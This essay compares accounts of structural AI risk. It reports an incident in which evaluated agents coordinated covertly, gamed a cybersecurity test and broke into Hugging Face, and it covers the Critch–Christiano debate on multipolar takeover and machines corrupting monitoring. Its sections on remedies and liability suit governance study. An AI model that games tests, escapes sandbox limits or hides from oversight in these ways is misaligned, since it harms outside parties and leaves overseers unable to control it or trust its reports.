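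These ratings do not support the incentive account over the delegation account. The definition of multi-agent risks covers harm from agents' incentives and from how their systems are connected, so the category belongs partly to each account. One expert described multi-agent systems more as a catalyst for other risks than as a risk in themselves. The ratings also came from different people. Sixty-eight participants claimed expertise in competitive dynamics and 109 in multi-agent risks, and people may specialise in the dangers that worry them most.

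The experts also rated a scenario in which companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competition fell from 16.6% to 7%, a larger proportional drop than for dangerous capabilities, which fell from 21.5% to 12%. One expert thought that the industry could easily cool the race with "a little bit of coordination". But a race is a collective action problem because the companies lack coordination, so a scenario in which everyone makes an effort assumes that they have already solved much of the problem.

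The ratings show what experts believe, which may differ from how companies decide. One participant expected AI companies to release models even when they know serious harm is likely, as car and chemical companies have done. That argument relies on evidence from other industries, and only nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company. *Prioritization of Risks* also acknowledges that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

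### The break-in at Hugging Face

More is known about one safety failure, in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

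About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately but communicated through an unauthorised message board. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, the agents found a way to cheat on their cybersecurity test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. California later alleged in a lawsuit that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face thinks the agents were looking for answers to the test, and says they gained access to five customer datasets.

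The delegation account fits these events well. One company was running many agents, which is single/multi delegation, and all three of the abilities that Critch and Krueger consider essential failed: comprehension, instruction and control. According to Fortune, OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The agents ignored the limits of the test, and the barriers meant to control them did not hold. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, this was a control problem, because the agents worked well with one another but served OpenAI badly. The agents were not competing in a market, and no market drove the cheating in Vaid's experiments either.

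There is little evidence that competitive haste played a part. The most suggestive events happened in the weeks before the attack. About a month before the first alarm, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and found that agents had gone online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They may have been in a hurry, or they may have misjudged an unfamiliar kind of warning.

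OpenAI (2026) says that no model planned for upcoming release took part in the attack, and that the unreleased model involved was a research prototype for internal use only. If so, staff were probably not rushing to meet a launch date for that model. They could still have felt pressure to keep the research moving, since prototypes help a company keep up with its rivals.

METR's investigation could not settle this, because it focused on the agents' behaviour and OpenAI had limited the period it covered. According to The Decoder, METR has called for deeper investigations of such incidents, for instance into whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour. To find out whether haste played a part, investigators would need to see what OpenAI's staff wrote to one another in June about what the company would lose by stopping. They could also check whether the company stopped similar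 tests more readily when it was under less pressure.

Incentives might have contributed even without a rival, because Hugging Face bore part of the damage. But the agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems, so the company had a strong reason to be careful. After the break-in and a similar incident at Anthropic, both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. Either a pause had been feasible all along, or the incidents had changed how much the companies valued one.

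### What a finding of fault would change

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

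If a court finds that a careful company would have foreseen and prevented the break-in, the event was not structural. The working test leads to the same conclusion, because OpenAI's agents probably would not have attacked Hugging Face in July if OpenAI had stopped the evaluation on 27 June and everyone else had acted as they did. OpenAI would then be to blame, though the delegation account could still be right about how the harm happened.

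OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A court deciding whether the company was negligent would instead ask what a careful company would have made of those signals at the time. OpenAI could point out that nobody had known about the software flaw its agents used to get online, but a company that asks agents to find and exploit flaws should expect them to find some. If many of the 80 incidents happened before July, OpenAI would find it even harder to say that the attack came as a surprise.

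However, a verdict might not settle the question of fault. California is suing under its laws on public nuisance and on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A ruling that OpenAI misled the public would show dishonesty, but not that the company could have prevented the break-in. A win for OpenAI would not prove that the event was structural either, because the state might have lost for lack of evidence.

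OpenAI has responded to California's lawsuit by saying that the state appears to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have described similar escapes, and the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its own cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. But OpenAI's response is a weak defence for the break-in itself, because other companies' troubles did not make its agents attack Hugging Face.

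The reply matters more for the wider risk. If OpenAI had been careful, another company's agents might still have broken into somebody's systems before long. So the risk of such a break-in could be structural even if OpenAI was to blame for this one. Likewise, the winner of the five-team race could be to blame for its recklessness even if the risk of a reckless winner was structural.

Competition can count against a company in court. In a separate case over harm to ChatGPT users, Florida alleges that OpenAI put profit before safety when it rushed to release its GPT-4o model to beat competitors, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. In the complaint, which includes claims of negligence, the state blames an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race," as ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*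 reports. Florida treats competition as OpenAI's motive for doing wrong, not as a force that left it no choice. If a court agreed, it would accept the incentive account's explanation of the harm and still find that someone was to blame.

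## Are the two accounts rivals or complements?

Florida's claims about OpenAI's haste and about the AI race could both be true of one release, so the delegation and incentive accounts may be compatible more generally. Andrew Critch, who helped develop the delegation account's terms, argued in a 2021 post that two explanations like these fit together. Paul Christiano disputed parts of his argument in the comments.

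### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several versions of a story in which competing companies automate until humanity dies out. In the first, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Rival technology companies turn it into software that advises managers and then replaces them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry automates. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction and raw materials, close deals so quickly that they begin to trade mostly with one another. They form a "production web" that can run without any outside company.

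For a while, people do well. Goods are cheap, and the workers the companies replace retire on generous terms. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them, but it is hard to make a legal case against a company that sells plenty of cheap goods. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, the factories are too well defended and too closely tied to everyday needs to shut down. Production gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need but machines don't.

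Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, some banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. In the fastest version, software organisations that trade in a digital currency take over much of the economy within about two years and become popular by giving away houses.

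The ending stays the same. Critch calls a pattern like this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it tends to continue when something disturbs it, and agent-agnostic because it matters little who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else.

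Competition keeps the production web on course in the same way, because faster companies take business from slower ones, no matter which companies they are. No single board is to blame under the working test for structural risk, because the other companies would have carried on without that board's company.

Critch offers two explanations of the disaster. The first, which he calls agent-focused, is that many people, companies and AI systems each played a significant part and none was mainly responsible. The second is that people gradually lost control and then died out because of competition to produce more. In his view, the two explanations are as compatible as chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. The first suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against harming humanity, and the second suggests easing the pressure to compete. He considers both remedies valuable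 and "arguably necessary".

Critch also imagines a war that starts with a false alarm. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each has promised to annihilate the other if attacked. A detector malfunctions, and the result is the same whether a machine retaliates by itself or officers retaliate on its advice. Either a better detector or less distrust between the countries would make such a war less likely, so Critch sees no need to choose between calling it an accident and calling it the result of a process.

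### Would well-aligned systems have prevented it?

Christiano objected that the story depends on AI systems that fail their own users. He asked why each company in the web would end up maximising production if its software served its shareholders. An AI chief executive that did what its board wanted would tell the board where events were heading and help look for a way out. If food and oxygen were running short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. Christiano concluded that the stories would "basically be resolved" if each system were well aligned with its user. He thought AI also posed other dangers that such alignment would not remove.

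Critch replied by describing how a board might lose touch with its AI chief executive. At first the AI meets the board regularly to check that it still understands what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer of them. The AI warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but the boards never reach an agreement.

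Christiano sees a clear case of misalignment in software that keeps a board happy day to day while drifting away from what its members really want. On the research podcast AXRP (2021), he defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its user wants. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, because small shortfalls add up. If each of 10,000 decisions has a 99.99% chance of matching the board's wishes, the chance that all of them do is 37%.

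The two men were partly arguing about a word, but their readings predict different results if one board restored its meetings while all the others carried on without them. If that company's shareholders ended up better off, the software had been failing them, and the company had a control problem. If the company lost its customers to faster rivals, the software had been serving the shareholders as well as it could in a bad situation, and the companies had a cooperation problem.

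Christiano expected the first result because he thought looking after people would cost a company very little. He imagined an economy in which people save 99% of their income on average and one person saves only 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of the world's wealth would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the loss is smaller, about 31%, and the person is still almost 7,000 times richer than at the start.

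Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run but thought that ignoring them might give a large advantage early on. He described two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group develops that cares mainly about efficiency, and its companies grow faster. Each step is too small to alarm anyone in power. The other culture then tolerates a similar group of its own to avoid falling behind. Christiano still couldn't see why the efficient group would win in the first place, unless it gained speed by using badly aligned AI, and Critch did not settle the point.

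Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that governments would let things go so far. A handful of countries control most of the world's wealth and weapons. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn these countries' leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was going to die, and that the leaders would have the motive and the power to stop it. He admitted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advisers, but he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch thought there was at least a 10% chance that a race between cultures would end in human extinction this century.

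In his more general reply, Critch expected companies to deploy an AI system once it was reliable enough to give its owners a competitive edge. That is a lower standard than being reliable enough for a world in which everyone else deploys one too. On this view, companies will solve the alignment problem only as far as doing so is profitable for each of them.

### What the exchange settled

Soon afterwards Christiano posted his own story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which ends in much the same way for a different reason. Each machine looks for plans that people will judge good in hindsight. The machines eventually corrupt the cameras and reports that people rely on, so everything appears to be going well while people lose control. Christiano stressed that none of these machines was trying to help people and failing because of the others.

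Rohin Shah compared the two stories and found them very similar. Critch's presents the disaster mainly as a failure to coordinate, and Christiano's presents it as a failure of alignment. Shah thought each story needed both failures, and that neither would be plausible if one of the failures were removed or made much less severe. Critch said he agreed.

Christiano and Critch also found common ground. Christiano accepted that people's ability to reach mutually beneficial deals matters in almost any story about human extinction. Critch said the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, not cooperation itself, and that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano replied that they broadly agreed.

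They left open how better alignment would affect when companies deploy AI, partly because companies keep so much about their plans confidential. They also disagreed about what new researchers should work on. Later readers of Critch's post were divided too. One had told everyone they mentored to study it, while another called it a distraction, arguing that the biggest problems concern what individual AI systems are trying to do.

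### Two questions about the same failure

Critch's comparison with chemistry and biology resembles an older idea in the philosophy of explanation. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel argued that every "why" question contains a contrast, often unstated. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly replied that the money was there. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed anyone at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocers.

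Garfinkel's other example is a rabbit that a fox has eaten. One explanation is that the rabbit walked past this particular fox at dusk, which is why this fox caught it at that moment. Another is that the area was full of foxes, which is why some fox was likely to eat it.

Suppose 20 foxes each have an independent 10% chance of catching a rabbit this year, which gives the rabbit an 88% chance of dying. Removing the fox that would have caught it at dusk lowers this to 86%, while removing half the foxes lowers it to 65%. Anyone who wants to protect rabbits therefore needs to explain the death by the number of foxes, even if an account of how one fox caught the rabbit is true in every detail.

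The delegation account is better at explaining why a particular AI system failed, and the incentive account may be better at explaining why some such failure was likely, so both can be right. The operator of Uber's test car had stopped watching a machine that usually worked, and so missed Elaine Herzberg. That explains why this operator failed on this night. Uber had also decided to leave one person alone in each car, which let it put more cars on the road. That decision helps explain why some operator was likely to fail on some night.

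The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed a related idea, program explanation, around 1990. Suppose someone boils water in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks. One molecule struck the glass hard enough to break it, but if that molecule had missed, another would have broken it, because the water was boiling. Jackson and Pettit say the temperature "programs" for the crack, meaning that it more or less guarantees some molecule will cause one. The temperature doesn't add a push of its own to the molecule's, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the crack was due to each.

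Competition in the production web is like the temperature of the boiling water. It more or less guarantees that some company will automate, whichever goes first. But a program explanation is only as good as the evidence that another cause would have produced the same result if the actual one hadn't. This is beyond doubt for boiling water but may not be for companies. One reader of Critch's post pointed out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers sometimes resist. If only one company could have built the management software, its decision mattered a great deal, and explaining the outcome by competition would hide that.

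The comparison with chemistry and biology also fails in one respect, because delegation and competition can vary separately, whereas nobody can change a body's biology without changing its chemistry. The Dutch tax authority, for example, delegated work to a model though it had no competitors. In such cases delegation and competition are separate causes, and whether they complement each other depends on how their effects combine.

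### Why the shares do not add up

When a harm needs two causes, each can seem to explain all of it, as the proposed drug-shortage experiment illustrated. Asking how much of the harm is due to each can therefore mislead. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% when delegation fails under competitive pressure, but only 1% if either cause is missing. Removing either cause would then eliminate nine-tenths of the risk.

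Removing either cause would then cut the risk by 9 points. Supporters of each account could truthfully say that their cause was responsible for 90% of the risk, even though the two shares add up to 180%.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, makes the shares add up to the total. It averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could be added. Gan used the same kind of averaging to compare the prize with the externality, and Critch mentioned the Shapley value to Christiano as a way to identify what an outcome is mostly due to. Here, failed delegation adds nothing if it comes first and 9 points if it comes second, so its share is 4.5 points, and competition gets the same. But no remedy has an effect of 4.5 points, because removing either cause first cuts 9 points and removing the other afterwards cuts nothing.

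The causes could also combine in the opposite way, with either one being enough for the full danger:

| What is present | Risk if disaster needs both causes | Risk if either cause is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cause | 1% | 1% |
| Only failed delegation | 1% | 10% |
| Only competitive pressure | 1% | 10% |
| Both causes | 10% | 10% |

If either cause alone is enough to produce the harm, removing just one of them achieves nothing, so both remedies are necessary. Shah's view of the production web implies instead that removing either cause would prevent the harm, so neither remedy is strictly necessary. Critch's agreement with Shah is therefore hard to reconcile with the statement in his post that both remedies are arguably necessary.

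The two statements are compatible if nobody can remove either cause completely. Suppose disaster needs both causes, and the extra 9 points of risk shrink in proportion to each. Reducing the risk from 10% to 2% would then require cutting one cause by 89%, or both by two-thirds. The two moderate cuts may be easier to achieve than the single large one.

Under this pattern, each remedy becomes less valuable as the other succeeds. Halving competitive pressure cuts the risk by 4.5 points if delegation has not improved, but by only 2.25 points if failures of delegation have already halved. The two accounts can therefore be complements as explanations while their supporters compete for the same money and staff.

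### Does a more reliable system make the world safer?

The accounts conflict more directly over what happens when a single AI system gets better at doing what its owner wants. Christiano thought this progress makes the world safer, because people who have to choose between alignment and speed will sacrifice less alignment if it is easier to achieve. Critch worried that owners will deploy a system sooner once it is reliable enough for them, before anyone has worked out how many such systems can safely coexist.

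Suppose a company would gain 10 from using an AI system. If the system fails, the company loses 100 and other people lose 900. The company will use it when the chance of failure is below 10%, but using it is worthwhile for everyone taken together only when the chance is below 1%.

| Chance of failure | Expected gain for the company | Expected gain for everyone | Does the company use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
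| 12% | −2 | −110 | No |
| 8% | 2 | −70 | Yes |
| 4% | 6 | −30 | Yes |
| 0.5% | 9.5 | 5 | Yes |

Researchers who cut the chance of failure from 12% to 8% do harm, because the company then starts using a system it had not been using, with an expected loss to everyone of 70. Researchers who cut it from 8% to 4% do good, because the company was already using the system. The two debt-collection firms ran into similar trouble when they both automated because the product had improved.

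If the company has a rival and would lose 5 in sales by holding back, it will use the system whenever the chance of failure is below 15%. It is therefore already using the system at 12%, and research that lowers the chance to 8% cuts the expected loss to everyone from 110 to 70, whereas the same research did harm without the rival. Stronger competition can thus strengthen the case for working on the reliability of single systems, which neither account would lead one to expect.

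Both men could be right about different systems, depending on whether unreliability is keeping a system out of use. The employees who spoke to Mills in 2026 suggest that unreliability is limiting the use of the strongest unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, a modest improvement in reliability could be harmful, since it might be enough to satisfy a company but not to protect outsiders. Christiano's view fits better where companies already use flawed systems heavily, as Anthropic's staff did with its unreleased Model 2.

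Two long reports from 2025 are often closer to Critch. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They say economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They argue that as AI takes over these roles, governments and companies will have less reason to look after people, even if every AI system follows its operator's goals, and that competition will push aside anyone who insists on keeping humans involved.

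Kulveit and colleagues also argue that some markets and governments already reward things that are bad for people, and that capable AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do. If it does, better delegation would make matters worse. They compare the future they fear to today's oil states, which can neglect their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that this picture includes only feedback that increases the danger. It leaves out people who see what is happening and organise against it, although new technology has often provoked resistance and open conflict. The criticism is fair when applied to the overall story, in which society moves towards catastrophe with little resistance. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and revolts, and argue that AI will weaken all three. They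 therefore differ from Jedlička mainly on timing, since opposition can work only while people still have enough power to make it effective.

Jedlička's reply makes the outcome depend on politics, which Jedlička expects to be turbulent, so it does not show that well-aligned systems would be enough. Shulman's argument about honest advisers answers *Gradual Disempowerment* more directly, because it gives leaders a reason to act before they lose control. Its weakness is that a slow loss of influence may never produce a moment when an adviser can tell leaders they are about to die. Critch has become more pessimistic. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to advanced AI and dies out as a result. This estimate is a personal judgement and covers a slightly different event from his 2021 estimate.

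Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, make claims that belong to both accounts. They hold that aligning each agent with its own user will not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge, which belongs to the incentive account. They cite Critch and Krueger and Sourbut and colleagues, among others, in support, so this is not independent evidence. But they also describe failures that need no conflict of interest, which belong to the delegation account. Agents with the same goal may still fail to coordinate, and errors that would be harmless in one agent may compound across a network.

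Most of the claims in these reports are compatible with Christiano's view, because a remedy can be insufficient and still do a great deal of good, as a seat belt does. His view conflicts with the stronger claim that better single systems might raise the total risk, and neither report measures how often that happens.

### Where the next researcher should go

Critch thought newcomers could do more good by studying bargaining and shared control among many people and many AI systems, but he did not want people who already worked on alignment to stop. Few people were working on the first problem, whereas technology companies will pay for alignment research anyway because they want their products to do as they are told.

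Suppose 1,000 researchers work on making single systems reliable and 50 work on cooperation, and each doubling of either group reduces the problem it works on by 10%. Fifty more researchers would reduce unreliability by 0.7% if they joined the larger group, or failures of cooperation by 10% if they joined the smaller one. If disaster requires both problems and the danger shrinks in proportion to each, they would reduce the danger about 14 times as much by joining the smaller group.

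That advantage depends on the two kinds of research being equally productive. If doubling the smaller group reduced the cause it works on by only 1%, the newcomers would do almost as much good in the larger one. Christiano doubted the value of the research Critch favoured, such as training AI agents in groups and finding ways for computers to combine many people's preferences. He thought coordination among AI systems would be much like coordination among people, and that it was generally more useful to help existing people and institutions cooperate.

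He also questioned whether companies would solve alignment without outside help. Customers may be happy with a system that only appears to do a good job, so they may not demand a better one. Few people were working on the problem in 2021, and a research field is hard to expand quickly, so people who started early could have a large effect even if companies later spent far more.

Shulman thought that AI systems could eventually do much of the research on cooperation themselves, if they were capable and aligned with their users. Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents lend this some support because they usually reached a truce, but they did so by abandoning the jobs their users had assigned. Many of the risks that Hammond and colleagues describe give reason for doubt, because they are collective action problems, which private companies have too little incentive to solve on their own, however capable their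 software is. Shulman's view is compatible with the incentive account, since he expected the more important coordination problems to come earlier, among the people developing AI.

Shah guessed that technical research on alignment was somewhat more valuable at the time, other things being equal, but that a person's own interest in the subject mattered more. He later said Critch had convinced him that the ranking was not very important. Critch said he would change his own advice if technology companies gave up on making their systems do what the companies want. They have not given up, but the employees who spoke to Mills describe companies that are trying hard without succeeding, which is how Christiano originally read the production web.

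## Which account points to better remedies?

Suppose a health ministry wants to stop the fifty hospitals from emptying the warehouse again. It could follow the delegation account and require a manager to approve any order above the usual 100 doses, which would give the rumour time to die down. Or it could follow the incentive account and make the wholesaler cap each hospital at 100 doses whenever orders exceed supply. The hospitals would then receive 5,000 of the 6,000 doses and the clinics would get their full 500, no matter how frightened the managers were.

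Either remedy could fail. A manager who expects the other forty-nine managers to approve double orders will approve one too, because a hospital that holds back alone gets only 58 doses. The cap works if there is one wholesaler, but if a dozen compete, hospitals can split their orders among them. To compare remedies, it helps to ask who has to act, whether one actor can adopt the remedy alone, how good the evidence for it is, and how it might backfire.

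### Safeguards along a chain of agents

Maya's furniture company could adopt most of the delegation account's remedies on its own. Its paying agent could refuse any payment order that lacks proof of a person's approval, so a request from the agent that reads bills would no longer be enough. Every agent could log the same reference number for a bill, so an investigator could trace the bill from start to finish and see on whose behalf each agent acted. The company could also limit each agent to known suppliers and small sums.

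Human sign-off is harder to sustain. If the agents take 600 actions an hour and a proper check takes five minutes, the company needs 50 reviewers to check them all. Tomašev and colleagues suggest controlling irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, more strictly than reversible ones, such as drafting an email. If only 2% of the 600 actions are irreversible, one reviewer can check all 12. Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to question an order that breaks no rule but makes little sense in context. But each question would take up some of a reviewer's time, and they don't test how well this would work.

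One company's safeguard can also cause problems at another. Maya's timber stopped coming because the merchant's agent misread a payment that her agent had put on hold. A standard message meaning "on hold for a routine check" might have prevented the chain of events, but only if both companies' agents used it.

Reid and colleagues classify AI deployments by how much common authority governs the agents. One organisation may govern every agent, several may agree on rules for a shared marketplace, or agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. A company that runs every agent can install any safeguard. A company whose agents meet others on the open internet depends on things it cannot supply alone, such as a standard way for agents to prove who they work for.

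The delegation account's main practical advantage is that an organisation can adopt its remedies alone. This is easiest when one organisation runs everything, but that is also when somebody is most likely to be to blame. The advantage is weaker for harms with no culprit, because they tend to arise between organisations, where even a simple safeguard needs an agreement.

Little evidence yet shows how well these safeguards work for AI agents. Reid and colleagues warn that some ways of overseeing agents depend on features of current models that may not last. The case for shared records is stronger. Economists could measure how pricing software affected German petrol prices only because stations had to report every change. But Anthropic's pricing agents matched one another's prices by watching a public list, so giving such records to a regulator may be safer than publishing them.

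### What stock markets learned about automatic halts

Automatic trading halts, or circuit breakers, have the longest track record of any remedy the delegation account suggests. US exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of 1987, but the flash crash of 2010 did not trigger them, because the Dow Jones index fell by only about 9% and the first halt required a 10% fall. Five weeks later, regulators approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they began to replace that rule with moving price bands and to bar trades outside them. They also lowered the first market-wide trigger to a 7% fall, which stops all share trading for 15 minutes.

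The new market-wide halt was triggered on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that it had worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without causing harm. That is encouraging, but the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody can know what would have happened without the halts. On three of the four days, shares closed lower than when trading stopped, though they never reached the next trigger, a fall of 13%.

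A trading halt can also encourage the rush it is supposed to prevent. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that traders who fear being locked out will sell early, which makes the price more likely to reach the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues found the same effect in another theoretical model, where prices swing more sharply as they approach the limit.

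China seems to have experienced this in January 2016. Under its new rule, a 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 7 January the market fell 5% soon after opening, paused, then fell to the 7% limit within about two minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rule that night, after four days of trading. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, so the rule may not have caused the whole fall. But sellers had little time to reconsider, because China's two triggers were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States.

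Stopping one part of a connected system may harm the rest. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders then could not see current prices for the shares some funds held, so they struggled to value those funds, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. If an AI company stopped a faulty purchasing agent, agents waiting for its orders could have similar problems.

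Halts would be harder to design for AI agents than for share trading. An exchange can watch a single public price, but no single number shows that a chain of agents is going wrong. The health ministry could watch total orders and freeze them for a day if they rose by half. An agent with information about this rule would have a reason to order before the freeze. Cancelling every order from the hour before the freeze would remove most of that reason, but it would also cancel orders from hospitals with real emergencies.

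Halts on share trading also work partly because every exchange has to observe them. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on, so sellers could go elsewhere. A halt fits the delegation account because it gives people time to understand what their programs are doing. But a regulator had to make competing exchanges stop together, and that requirement is a remedy from the incentive account.

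### Who pays when everyone contributed?

Liability is the incentive account's most direct answer to externalities, because it makes a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. The company that skipped the $10 million safety test would run it if it had to pay for all $30 million of the expected harm, not just $6 million. On the break-in at Hugging Face, the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* similarly argues that people who use connected computers should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

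One government can impose liability without waiting for others, and AI companies cannot easily avoid it if they want to sell in a large market. But ordinary negligence law requires a careless party, so it fails when nobody is to blame. Strict liability removes that obstacle because it applies even to careful companies. A clinic would still have to show which hospital caused its shortage, and any hospital could reply that if it had held back, the clinics would have received only two more doses in total.

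The Supreme Court of California dealt with a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). It let a woman sue several makers of a harmful drug although she could not tell which of them had made the pills her mother took. Each company that could not prove it hadn't made those pills would pay according to its share of the market. If the fifty hospitals split the cost of the clinics' 214 missing doses equally, each would pay for about four.

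Making each hospital pay for four doses would compensate the clinics but would not stop the rush, because a hospital that held back alone would be 42 doses short. Making each hospital pay for the full 214 doses would deter the rush, but the clinics would then collect fifty times their loss. Liability works well when one company's care makes a difference, but less well when each actor contributes only a little to the harm and would lose a lot by holding back alone.

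Liability can also discourage openness, since a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to reveal less. California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

### Licences, audits and the new state laws

Licensing acts before harm occurs. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new aircraft. A company would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model must meet, and the company would plan experiments to test each one. The company could deploy the model only if the results showed that it met them all.

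When the proposal appeared, US airlines had suffered only two deaths since 2010, while operating more than ten million flights a year. But the FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX after letting Boeing's employees do much of the certification work. The plane then crashed twice abroad, killing 346 people. A regulator that lacks the staff or skill to judge a complex product has to delegate too, and may lose the understanding it needs to refuse approval.

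*Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a full list of requirements for a safe model or reliable experiments to test them. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and lack reliable proof that they will work on stronger systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A licence based on weak tests might make companies and customers overconfident. A licence that applied only at release would also miss internal prototypes like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so *Certified Safe* recommends that licensing start before training.

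US states have chosen less demanding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits do not start until 2028.

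An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own published framework. A developer could therefore weaken its framework and still pass, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. The fines are also small relative to the developers' revenue. The law's full requirements apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, while the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even if the company with the $10 million safety test were certain to pay the higher fine for skipping it, its losses would rise only from $6 million to $9 million, so it would still skip the test.

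A more basic limitation is that these laws barely address harm with no one to blame. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a developer's model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also help make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or escape human control. According to Levi and colleagues, the California and New York laws use the same three categories. The rush for drugs would fit none of these categories, because every purchasing agent did what its hospital wanted.

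### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

If one company's restraint achieves little, the obvious remedy is for several companies to slow down together. They would not have to wait for a legislature, but US competition law is an obstacle. An agreement among rivals to delay new products looks much like a cartel, in which sellers restrict supply to protect their profits.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to limit development together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the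 Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies agreed to slow AI down. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) explains that the consumers built their case from the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust exemption, and Sam Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The lawsuit may fail, but it gives any company's lawyers a reason to advise against even discussing a joint pause.

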